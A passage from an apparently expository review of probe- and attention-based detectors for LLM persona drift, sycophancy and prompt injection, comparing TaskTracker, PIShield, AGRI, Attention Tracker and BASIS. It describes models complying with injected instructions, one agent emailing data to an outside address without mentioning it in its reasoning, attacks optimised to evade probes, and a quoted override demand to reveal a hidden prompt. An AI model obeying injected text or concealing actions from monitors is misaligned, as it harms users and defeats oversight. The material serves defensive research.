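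Capping cut harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using these same evaluations, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. The jailbreaks also assigned the model a harmful persona outright, so they don't test slow drift. The evidence on drift comes from individual conversations. In one, Llama 3.3 70B gradually left its usual character while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping mitigated this behavior.

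The axis could help prevent such harm whether or not anyone intended it. But it is a flawed detector of manipulation, because a distressed user who isn't manipulating the model will lower the score. It could also miss a user who keeps disputing the date of a battle until the model gives in, since apologising politely and agreeing is normal behaviour for an assistant.

### When a direction changes its meaning

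Persona vectors and the assistant axis both rely on a direction meaning the same thing at turn 20 as it did at turn 1. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed that this can fail for a probe of factuality. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer to distinguish factual answers from false ones. They then summed, over the questions, the probe's score φ for the factual answer minus its score for the false one:

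margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer)].

A question adds 3 to the margin if its factual answer scores 2 and its false answer scores −1, and subtracts 3 if the scores are swapped.

The scores did swap after a short prompt instructed the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained it with examples from that prompt. They then tested the retrained probe on two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

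The margin stayed positive for general science questions in both conversations but became negative for questions about the topic under discussion. The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The flip occurred even though another model had written the conversations and Gemma had only read them as its own. The change was much smaller after stories that were clearly science fiction.

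Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, without lasting change to its stored knowledge. In a scripted argument between two speakers about machine consciousness, the scores swung back and forth as the model switched sides. They tested only a few conversations, and some of the questions about consciousness have no settled answers, though the questions about chakras have clearer ones.

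If sustained pressure has the same effect, a fixed probe could score the false date of the battle as factual once the model has given in, and the monitor would miss the false statement because the model would appear honest. An observer could check the probe by adding questions with known answers to a copy of the conversation. These questions would have to be about the disputed topic, because the probe still scored general facts correctly, so the observer would already need to know the answers on that topic.

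### The user who is right and the user who persists

Lee came close to testing the two users in the battle example. Lee trained a probe to predict when a model would repair a wrong answer, then used it to predict when the model would abandon a right one. With short replies, the probe's AUROC on the second task was 0.57 to 0.69, which suggests that both changes partly reflect one general readiness to switch. With replies of up to 1,024 tokens, the range was 0.41 to 0.60, and the probe didn't improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence. Good and bad changes of mind therefore no longer seem to reflect the same readiness when the model can reason, but the probe's failure doesn't provide a way to distinguish them. The user also sent the same bare objection in every case, so the test didn't include a user who offered evidence or one who persisted.

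Steering Qwen3-4B to keep its answers stopped it from abandoning right ones, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that when models faced a unanimous group, methods that kept them from following wrong peers also kept them from following right ones.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest internal separation between a model's agreement with a user's true claims and its agreement with false ones. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, a linear direction separated the two with an AUROC above 0.97. Adding a direction for false agreement made the model agree with false claims more, and left its agreement with true claims almost unchanged. However, the main experiments used only questions that the model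 could already answer correctly, so they exclude cases where a user rightly corrects a mistaken model. The linear direction may also reflect whether the claim is true, which the model knew in these cases, rather than why the model agreed.

There seems to be no published test of whether any internal measure can distinguish a model that was justifiably corrected from one that was worn down. Such a test would need to vary whether the user is right independently of whether the user offers evidence, and keep the number of turns the same. A measure that tracks the reason for a change should then give different scores when the user quotes a history book and when the user only repeats the objection, even if the model switches to the same date both times. Like the invented approval in the refund email, a quotation from an invented history book could still defeat the measure, unless the model could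 already identify the book as fake.

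## Finding injected instructions with probes on hidden states

Injected instructions are easier to label than manipulation by a persistent user, which depends partly on whether the user is right. A researcher who plants an instruction in a document knows where it is and can train a probe on thousands of such examples. Researchers began with single documents in 2024, and by 2026 they were probing agents before every turn. Their probes often detect injected text with AUROCs above 0.9, even in models that go on to follow it.

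### Comparing activations before and after reading

In *Are you still on track!?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced TaskTracker, a detector of injected instructions for assistants that use a retrieved document to answer a user's request. They looked for a change in the task the model represents, which they call task drift, because they thought it would be too error-prone to define what counts as an instruction or as malicious.

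TaskTracker runs the model twice, once on the user's request alone and once on the request followed by the document. Both times, a template asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model never writes the list. TaskTracker records the activation at the last token before the answer would begin, then subtracts:

Δ = activation(request and document) − activation(request alone).

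The subtraction removes much of what depends on the user's own request. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and a request for a summary gives (2, 1). Adding a clean document changes this to (2.5, 1.2), and adding a document with an injected instruction changes it to (2.6, 3). A request for a translation gives (5, 4), which a clean document changes to (5.5, 4.2). The second number is higher for this clean document than for the one with the injected instruction, so no threshold on it would flag only the injection. But Δ is (0.5, 0.2) for both clean documents and (0.6, 2) for the one with the injection, so a threshold of 1 on the second number of Δ separates them.

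The training set had 418,110 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues took paragraphs from Wikipedia and planted ordinary tasks in them, such as trivia questions, at the beginning, middle or end. They fitted a logistic regression to Δ at each of several layers. They also trained a small neural network to place the request alone close to the request with a clean document and further from poisoned examples, and used the distance as the score.

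The training examples included no jailbreaks or malicious instructions, but the test examples did. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the logistic regression reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at each model's best layer, but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the earliest layer tested.

Another test suggests that the later layers encode more than the topic of the injected text. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether probes on Phi-3 3.8B could distinguish documents that told the model to answer a question from documents that contained the same question as a natural part of the prose. The AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23.

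The score also depends on how the user's prompt describes the document. When Mixtral 8x7B summarised chat logs full of other people's requests, the average distance was 1.15 with a prompt that described the text only as a conversation. It fell to 0.54, about the level for clean documents, when the model was firmly instructed to ignore any instructions in the text. But distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so a high score does not mean that the model will follow the injected instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they don't know whether the probe detects the meaning of the tasks or something structural, such as a change in where the instructions appear.

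TaskTracker works less well on much longer text. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on two collections of documents of up to 10,000 words. It wrongly flagged 86% of the documents without injected instructions in one collection and 71% in the other. They were comparing it with their own detector, but the result is plausible because TaskTracker was trained on single paragraphs.

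### Reading the document without the request

Zou and colleagues built PIShield, a detector that needs only one forward pass and doesn't use the user's request. They reasoned that a model trained to follow instructions should represent whether a text contains any, including injected ones. They give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a user message containing only the document and read the activation at the last token of the input.

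They labelled 10,000 texts as clean and 10,000 as contaminated. The clean texts were Wikipedia passages of 100 to 10,000 words and shorter inputs from a dataset for training assistants. To make the contaminated texts, they inserted instructions from the same dataset at random places in Wikipedia passages, appended them to the shorter inputs, or used them alone. They trained a logistic regression at every layer on 80% of the examples and kept the one that was most accurate on the other 20%, which for this model was at layer 14. They set the threshold for flagging a text at a probability of 0.5.

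PIShield flagged 0.5% of clean inputs on average across six datasets and missed 1.4% of attacks across eight. It took about 0.03 seconds per input, compared with 0.52 for TaskTracker.

Because the probe's input leaves out the user's request, the probe can't take the user's permission into account. A README with installation commands gives exactly the same activation whether or not the user asked the agent to install the program. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may raise false alarms when a document legitimately contains instructions. None of its clean training examples contained instructions, so the classifier didn't have to learn to distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones.

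Zou and colleagues also let an attacker use the internals of both the model and the probe. The attacker adjusts the injected text to minimise

−log(1 − *p*) + λ · *L*,

where *p* is the probability that PIShield assigns to "contaminated", *L* measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's desired reply, and λ sets the balance between them. The first term is small when the probe is fooled, and the second is small when the attack works. After 100 rounds of optimisation on each of 400 examples, PIShield still missed at most 2% on any of four datasets. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict, because text that makes the model obey also makes the injection easier to detect.

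Attacks can sometimes evade a probe and still make the model comply. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-4B to detect users who try to override the instructions of a customer service assistant. At a false positive rate of 5%, the probe caught every attack in their test. When they optimised the attacks against the probe's score, it caught 48%, and the model still complied.

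### Probing an agent before each turn

An agent may read a dozen tool results in one task, only one of which contains an injection. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, by Dong and colleagues, applies a probe each time the agent is about to write. The label is positive if the latest tool result contains injected text and negative otherwise, whatever the agent does next. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The agent opens the bill, which contains an injected instruction, and then looks up the account balance. The label is positive right after the agent opens the bill but negative right after it receives the balance, even though the injected text is still in its context.

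Dong and colleagues read the activation at the tag that opens the agent's reply or within a few tokens of it, depending on the model's chat format. They rescale each number in the activation to have the same average and spread across the training examples, then train a linear probe for each layer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

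where *N* is the number of examples, *y* is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and *p* is the probe's probability that the example is positive. If the probe gives a positive example a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.1, it adds about 2.3, so training strongly penalises confident mistakes.

Dong and colleagues took their examples from AgentDojo, combining its four simulated applications with four system prompts and six attack templates. This gave 92 valid settings and about 61,600 planned runs for most models. They trained on eight settings. Their strictest test used 16 others, in which the application, the system prompt and the attack template were all absent from training. The table shows the results for eight open models and how often attacks succeeded when the agent read an injection.

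| Model | Parameters | Best layer | AUROC, strictest test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 7 of 24 | 0.979 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 34 of 36 | 0.976 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 2 of 32 | 0.934 | 13.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 20 of 24 | 0.977 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 18 of 64 | 0.936 | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 53 of 60 | 0.951 | 2.8% |
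| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 38 of 78 | 0.948 | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 92 of 93 | 0.960 | 1.5% |

The paper's main text reports an AUROC of 0.977 for Kimi K3, but its appendix reports 0.960, the figure shown here. The overall range is 0.934 to 0.979 with either figure. A model doesn't necessarily resist injections just because a probe detects them well. Qwen3-8B, for example, has one of the highest AUROCs and by far the highest attack success rate.

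These AUROCs are somewhat optimistic, because Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer by its score on the strictest test itself. They present the figures as describing where the signal is strongest, and recommend choosing the layer on separate data before using a probe. Two of the four unseen attack templates also closely resemble one of the two training templates, which wraps the attacker's task in a message signed with the user's name. They use the same message, either without its opening paragraph or with the necessary tool calls added.

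### How far the signal carries

The probes need little training data. On Qwen3-8B, 256 examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909 on the strictest test, and a GLM-5.2 probe trained on just one setting reached 0.944. With few examples, the Qwen3-8B probe did much better on its training data than on the test, which suggests it was learning quirks of those examples. The gap narrowed as the training set grew.

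The Qwen3-8B probe also worked outside AgentDojo. On about 15,000 moments from two other agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, it reached an AUROC of 0.965 without retraining. Dong and colleagues then translated AgentDojo into Chinese. A probe trained in English scored 0.940 on the Chinese version, and one trained in Chinese scored 0.953 on the English version.

Qwen3-8B also read transcripts that other models had produced. A probe on its activations detected injections about as well as probes trained on those models' own activations. A small open model could therefore monitor a closed model whose activations are unavailable. But Qwen3-8B's activations can't show how another model interpreted the text, so the probe must be detecting that the other model was exposed to an injection.

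The signal weakens as the agent responds. A separate Qwen3-8B probe that read the end of the model's reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.935, and one that read the end of its tool call reached 0.794. Predicting whether an attack will succeed is also harder than detecting that the model has been exposed to one. Dong and colleagues' probes for attack success reached AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891.

Dong and colleagues tested whether attackers could hide the signal, using two attacks on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B. In the first, another language model rewrote the injected tool result until the agent carried out the attacker's task. On 500 successful runs per model, the best existing probes had AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen and 0.992 for Gemma. In the second, they appended a sentence that told the agent not to represent the attack internally, and the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.956, respectively.

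Neither attack used the probe's score. The rewriting model searched for text that the agent would follow, and it was not rewarded for finding text that the probe would miss. The appended sentence explicitly mentions prompt injection, which may make detection easier. Wen and colleagues ran a harder test by optimising an attack against their own probe, and Dong and colleagues say that they did not run a test like this.

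A probe can also score well on AgentDojo partly by detecting how far the conversation has progressed. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated the training procedure on six open models. A classifier given only seven numbers describing the conversation's position and length reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 on applications absent from training. When they compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the injection, the probes' median AUROC was 0.90. The probes do detect injected text, but less well than the figures in the table suggest.

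### The gap between knowledge and action

Agents can obey injected text even when it leaves a clear trace in their hidden states. Dong and colleagues describe this as a *knowledge–action gap*, in which the model represents its exposure to an attack but doesn't connect that information to a safe action.

They trace the knowledge to pre-training, when a model learns to continue text. They gave the same agent transcripts, in plain text, to base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have not been trained as assistants. New probes on these models reached AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. On this account, later training teaches a model to act as an agent but doesn't reliably teach it to use what it already represents.

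In tests of PIShield, by contrast, Zou and colleagues found no layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that gave both few false alarms and few misses, and they concluded that training to follow instructions is essential. The models and inputs differ, so the results don't strictly conflict. But in the agent transcripts, a probe could also use position and length as clues, and a base model could represent these without representing an instruction as something to obey. PIShield's clean and contaminated documents both varied widely in length, which made length a poorer clue.

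Dong and colleagues studied the gap using 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and the probe had detected it. All the turns came from two settings in which attacks worked especially well. They used GPT-5.4 to sort the turns into three groups based on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and tool call in each turn.

| What the model did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never discussed the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
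| Recognised the risk but did not defend against it | 298 | 47.0% |
| Recognised the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

In almost half of the turns, the model wrote that something was wrong but its action didn't reflect it. Dong and colleagues count these as unsafe responses. In some, the action carried out or prepared the attacker's task, but GPT-5.4's instructions didn't require that for a turn to be counted, so 47.0% is not a rate of harmful actions.

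Some attacks also failed without an explicit defence by the agent. A turn in the safe group predicted, with 92.9% precision and 47.8% recall, that the attack would eventually fail. Those figures imply that the attack failed in about 272 of the 634 cases, and that in about 142 of these the agent had not defended itself at the turn in question. It may have defended itself later or gone back to the user's task.

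In the 438 turns where the model mentioned the risk, its output shows that it recognized the risk, even without the probe. In the 196 turns where it didn't, the only evidence of recognition is that the probe fired, and a probe can fire because of something correlated with the injection. The model may not have registered the danger in those turns, rather than having known about it and failed to act.

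As Yu and colleagues found, information can be readable in a model well before it affects the reply. Wen and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish attacks from ordinary questions with at least 80% accuracy at each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. To find out when this information affects the reply, they took cases in which the model had complied with a user's attempt to override its instructions. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt with the average activation from cases in which the model had resisted. The replacement had little effect before layer 19, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 92% of cases.

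This makes a gap between knowledge and action more plausible, but it is weaker evidence about injected documents. Wen and colleagues repeated the test with 600 injections in retrieved text, and an average taken from that same set worked no better than a random vector of equal size. An average taken from direct attacks did work on a smaller set of 44 injections. Replacing a single activation also had a much weaker effect in agents and in models that reason before they answer, which are the kind Dong and colleagues studied.

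### A warning that the probe triggers

Dong and colleagues built a defence called Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention (AGRI) to close the gap. Before each turn, the probe scores the agent's activation. If the probability of an injection is above 0.5, the application writes the first few sentences of the agent's reasoning. These state that the agent has just seen untrusted content that may contain an injected task, that it must not carry out such a task, and that it will identify what the user originally asked for. The agent then continues reasoning from there. The warning stays on for the next three turns, in case the injection takes effect later.

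The researchers tested AGRI on six models in eight of the hardest settings, with 3,408 attack trials per model. They also measured utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed, in 291 runs without attacks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AGRI | Utility, no defence | Utility, AGRI | Utility, warning on every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% | 54.3% |
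| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% | 91.1% |

The largest loss of utility was 5.6 percentage points, on Qwen3.5-9B. With only 291 runs, changes of two or three points could be due to chance, and Qwen3-8B's apparent gain is probably one of these.

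Most of the protection against attacks comes from the warning. When it appeared on every turn, attack success on Qwen3-8B was 3.6%, about the same as when the probe controlled it. The probe improves utility by keeping the warning out of most turns that don't need it. The warning's role also limits what AGRI can show about the knowledge–action gap. The warning tells the agent that an injection may be present, so it could work just as well on an agent that had not represented one. Any detector could trigger the warning, and Dong and colleagues did not compare the probe with a text filter for this purpose.

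Adding a safety reminder to every tool result is a simpler defence, and it did almost as well on some models. It cut attack success on Qwen3.5-27B to 0.1%, with a utility of 89.0%. On Qwen3-8B, attack success was still 18.2% with the reminder, so the probe and warning helped most on the models that were easiest to manipulate.

Dong and colleagues ran 4,260 trials on Qwen3-8B at five thresholds. In 108 of them, the warning appeared but the agent still did what the attacker wanted. In one, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris open on Sunday. After the warning, the agent correctly restated this request and chose a restaurant, then emailed its notes to an outside address with the subject line "All messages with Travel Agency". Its reasoning never mentioned sending anything, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

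### What the probes track

A high AUROC doesn't show which property of the activations a probe uses. Dong and colleagues wrote 128 statements that might describe that property. Of these, 96 concerned injection, such as "Prompt-injection risk is present," and 32 were unrelated controls.

To find out how far a model agrees with a statement, they begin its reasoning with a choice between the statement, labelled A, and its opposite, labelled B. They read the probabilities the model gives to the two letters as its next token, then repeat the question with the order reversed in case the model favours one letter. The model's belief in the statement is the average

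*s* = ½ [*P*(A, original order) + *P*(B, reversed order)].

If the model gives the statement 0.9 in the first order and 0.7 in the second, *s* is 0.8.

A statement describes the probe well if this belief rises and falls with the probe's score and also predicts whether an injection is present. The measure combines both:

*B* = √(α · γ).

Here α is the absolute value of the rank correlation between the belief and the probe's score, and γ rescales the belief's AUROC so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect ranking as 1. For Qwen3-8B, the best belief was that a tool output contains a directive about how the model should respond. Its rank correlation with the probe was 0.421 and its AUROC was 0.947, so γ is about 0.894 and *B* is about 0.613.

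The statement most closely tied to the probe's score differed between models. The same statement also came first for Qwen3.5-27B, but for gpt-oss-20b it was that a tool result appears to contain malicious instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was that the input tries to make the model leak its prompt. For Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.2, it was that there is a risk that injected instructions are influencing the planned response, and for Kimi K3, that there is a risk that the model is about to follow them. The general statement that injection risk is present ranked between 3rd and 87th.

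Dong and colleagues conclude that probes on different models can use different cues for the same task. The ranks exaggerate the differences because many of the statements overlap. On Kimi K3, the best statement scored 0.706 and the general one 0.673. The evidence for their conclusion is stronger on Gemma 4 31B, where the scores were 0.668 and 0.464.

The three models whose best statements were about the planned response had the lowest attack success rates, averaging 1.6% compared with 13.6% for the other five. Dong and colleagues suggest that these models resist because they connect signs of an injection to what they are about to do. With only eight models, the pattern could have many other causes. Qwen3.5-2B had a rate of 3.0%, close to Gemma's 2.8%, although Qwen's best statement was that untrusted content addresses the assistant directly. Qwen completed only 55% of its tasks, so it may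 sometimes fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons it fails at the user's task.

The probe reads an activation before the question appears, and the model answers afterwards, so the question may prompt the model to notice something it had not yet represented. The beliefs inferred from its answers are therefore only indirect evidence of what the probe reads. Dong and colleagues accept that their method finds associations and can't show that any of these beliefs drives the model's behaviour. Still, the answers are better evidence than the probe's score that the model recognises an injection. When asked, Qwen3-8B could usually tell that a tool result contained an attempt to direct it, yet in ordinary runs it carried out the attacker's task about a quarter of the time.

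## Telling an attack that is present from one that is working

A model often ignores an injected instruction that it has read. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added injections to 500 short texts and had Qwen3-8B classify each text as positive or negative. With a plain prompt and no defence, the model followed the injected instruction in 178 cases. Their injection detector flagged all 500 texts, so an application that refused every flagged text would refuse the 322 requests in which the attack had failed.

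The reverse problem, a low score for an attack that works, is more dangerous. A detector that responds most strongly to blatant attacks may give low scores to subtle ones, which the model may be more likely to follow. Exposure, recognition, influence and compromise don't always occur together, so a detector built for one can miss another.

### Attention Tracker

Injected text can affect the reply only through attention, so attention is a natural place to look for influence. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examined where the last token of the prompt attends, just before the model starts to write. Some heads put much of their weight on the application's instruction when the data is clean, but shift weight to the injected instruction when the data contains one. Hung and colleagues call this the *distraction effect*.

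Only a few heads show the effect reliably. To find them, the researchers took 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple injection at the end. For each head, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its attention to the instruction, and kept the head if

μ<sub>clean</sub> − 4σ<sub>clean</sub> > μ<sub>attack</sub> + 4σ<sub>attack</sub>.

Suppose a head averages 0.80 on clean data with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.40 on attacks with a standard deviation of 0.05. It passes because the clean average minus four standard deviations (0.68) is greater than the attack average plus four standard deviations (0.60). If both standard deviations were 0.06, it would fail because these values would be 0.56 and 0.64.

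The *focus score* is the average attention to the instruction across the heads that pass the selection rule, and a low score indicates an attack. On Llama 3 8B, the rule kept 0.3% of the heads and gave an AUROC of 0.986 on a public dataset, compared with 0.821 when all heads were used. Across five small models and two datasets, the AUROCs ranged from 0.97 to 1.00.

Hung and colleagues also found that the types of attack that succeeded most often drew the most attention away from the instruction. This suggests that the score is related to how much an attack influences the model. But they compared types of attack, so this doesn't show whether the score can distinguish a successful attack from a failed one of the same type.

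The method works much less well on agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on the banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, using the same five models, and found an average AUROC of 0.57, though the exact figure is uncertain because there were only 51 samples. On Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of the heads paid more attention to the user's instruction when an attack was present, and Attention Tracker's rule discards all such heads. A classifier that could use shifts in either direction averaged 0.94 across the models after training on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data. So attention in agents does carry a signal, but a detector has to learn it from agent data. HiddenLayer, a security company, sponsored the study and employs Kawasaki.

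### One ratio and two probes

BASIS uses attention to answer two questions: whether the input contains an injection, and whether the model will obey it. For each head, it computes

ρ = *S*<sub>ins</sub> / (*S*<sub>ins</sub> + *S*<sub>data</sub> + ε).

Here *S*<sub>ins</sub> is the last token's total attention to the trusted instruction, *S*<sub>data</sub> is its total attention to the untrusted data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio leaves out the rest of the head's attention, which goes to role tags and other structural tokens.

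Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its weight to the instruction, 0.10 to an email and 0.60 to structural tokens. Ignoring ε, ρ is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If an injected sentence in the email shifts 0.20 of the weight from the instruction to the email, ρ falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25.

BASIS feeds the ratios from all heads to two linear probes. Qin and colleagues trained the presence probe to distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. They trained the breach probe only on attacked inputs, after letting the model answer each one and checking whether it had produced the attacker's text. The breach probe therefore estimates the chance of compromise given that an injection is present. BASIS rejects an input only if

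*p*<sub>presence</sub> > τ<sub>*p*</sub> and *p*<sub>breach</sub> > τ<sub>*b*</sub>,

where the two values of τ are thresholds. With both thresholds at 0.5, an email that scores 0.98 for presence and 0.10 for breach goes through, even though BASIS has detected the injection.

Training pushes most of the weights to zero. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically uses about 10 heads, and a lower ratio raises the score in most of them. The breach probe uses 100 to 300 heads, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights, so a fall in the ratio from 0.75 to 0.25 can raise or lower the breach score, depending on the head.

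The two sets of weights are nearly perpendicular, which Qin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model's awareness of an injection is distinct from its hijacking by it. This is weak evidence, because Qwen3-8B has more than a thousand heads, and two sparse sets of weights over that many heads would probably be nearly perpendicular by chance. The probes' predictions are a better test of whether the two are distinct.

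### How well BASIS predicts compromise

Qin and colleagues measured false alarms on attacks that the model would have resisted. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on the classification task, with 500 attacks on each of six prompts. Each prompt keeps the protections of the one above it and adds another.

| Prompt | Attacks resisted | Resisted attacks that BASIS blocked | Attacks that would succeed | Of these, missed by BASIS |
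|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 322 | 12.4% | 178 | 8 |
| Instruction in the system role | 235 | 8.9% | 265 | 19 |
| Tags around the data | 457 | 9.2% | 43 | 9 |
| Cue for the answer | 450 | 6.2% | 50 | 6 |
| Reminder after the data | 500 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Warning about injections | 500 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 |

The presence probe alone blocked every attack that the model resisted, in all six rows. Across six models and four tasks, the full system, BASIS, blocked 18.4% of the resisted attacks and caught 93.2% of the successful ones. It did worst on translation, where it blocked 30.7% of the resisted attacks. With Qwen3-32B as the translator, up to 18.8% of all attacks succeeded despite BASIS.

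The presence score is a poor predictor of which attacks will succeed. Among attacked inputs, it predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. A single probe trained on clean and attacked inputs, with success as its label, reached 0.949. The improvement therefore comes almost entirely from training on whether attacks succeed, rather than from using two probes.

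The figure of 0.953 may overstate how well the breach probe works. Qin and colleagues give one AUROC for each model and task, apparently pooling the six prompts, and some prompts are much easier to attack than others. Based on the counts in the table, a score based only on which prompt was in use would have an AUROC of about 0.85, compared with the probe's 0.986 for this model and task. But recognising the prompt can't explain the results within each row. With the plain prompt, BASIS caught 170 of the 178 attacks that would have succeeded while blocking only about 40 of the 322 others.

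The attacks are also unusually uniform. In every one, the injection comes after the genuine text and demands an exact reply and nothing else. A presence probe trained on one of the six types of attack detected each of the others with an AUROC of 1.000, but the shared ending makes this weaker evidence that the probe generalises. A language model that judged only the text reached 0.985. Other defences have learned such regularities. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to resist injections rejected up to 90% of harmless tasks that came late in the prompt, compared with less than 10% otherwise.

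Attackers who can see the breach probe's score can make the probe less effective. When the researchers optimised 50 attacks to make the model obey while keeping that score low, BASIS caught 73.3% of the successful ones, down from 94.0% for ordinary attacks. This means 24% of the 50 attacks succeeded despite BASIS. BASIS caught every successful attack in three other tests of this kind, including the two that targeted the presence probe.

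Qin and colleagues also tested known-answer detection, an older method that fails for a different reason. It prompts the model to repeat a known word while ignoring the untrusted text, and flags an attack if the word is missing from the output. The AUROC was 0.980 on Gemma 2 2B but 0.500 on Qwen3-8B, which kept repeating the word despite the injections. The method detects only attacks that divert the model from this test task, so it misses those that would divert it only from its real task.

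### Five detectors on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, each with a labelled task followed by labelled external content. A language model classified 800 attacks as successful on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

The five detectors were Attention Tracker, PIShield, the exposure probe from Dong and colleagues, a role probe adapted from Ye and colleagues, and a classifier based on the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. Gupta and Tembey did not train any of them to predict whether an attack succeeded. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating successful or failed attacks from the benign prompts.

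| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On both models, the first three detectors did better on successful attacks and the last two did better on failed ones. A single overall score would hide this. Since 40% of the attacks on Qwen succeeded, Attention Tracker's overall AUROC there is

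(0.4 × 0.949) + (0.6 × 0.691) = 0.794.

PIShield's AUROC across all attacks is 0.793, about the same as Attention Tracker's, although Attention Tracker is far better at detecting the attacks that succeed. If only 10% of the attacks had succeeded, and each detector's AUROCs for successful and failed attacks had stayed the same, PIShield's overall AUROC would have been 0.872 and Attention Tracker's 0.717.

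Gupta and Tembey suggest that the two groups of detectors measure different things. PIShield and the Jacobian lens may respond to the model's recognition of an injection, which is strongest when the injection is so explicit that the model rejects it. The other three detectors may respond to the injection's influence on the model, because they measure where the model's attention goes, how much authority it gives the text, or its state just before it replies.

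### Other explanations for the split

This explanation doesn't fit the two linear probes well. PIShield and Dong and colleagues' exposure probe both read the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and both learn to detect that an injection is present. These shared features can't explain why PIShield does better on failed attacks and the exposure probe does better on successful ones. The difference might come from the training data, because Gupta and Tembey trained PIShield on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts but trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo. Each probe may have learned the style of the attacks it was trained on.

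Differences in wording could produce much of the same pattern. One failed attack placed a demand to ignore all rules and reveal the hidden prompt in meeting notes, while a successful one placed a request for as much exploitable detail as possible in a record of a failed login. If blatant attacks fail more often, a detector of blatant wording will do better on failed attacks, whether or not the model recognises them. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that wording, length, source and type of attack may affect the scores, but they didn't include a text-only classifier, which would have helped to test this.

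Length matters most for Attention Tracker. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 20-token task and 80 tokens of content has a focus of 0.20. With 380 tokens of content, its focus falls to 0.05, even without an injection. The benign prompts had the same template as the attacks but not necessarily the same length. Hung and colleagues found that longer data lowered the focus score only slightly on Llama 3, but the weak results on AgentDojo suggest this may not hold for long tool outputs.

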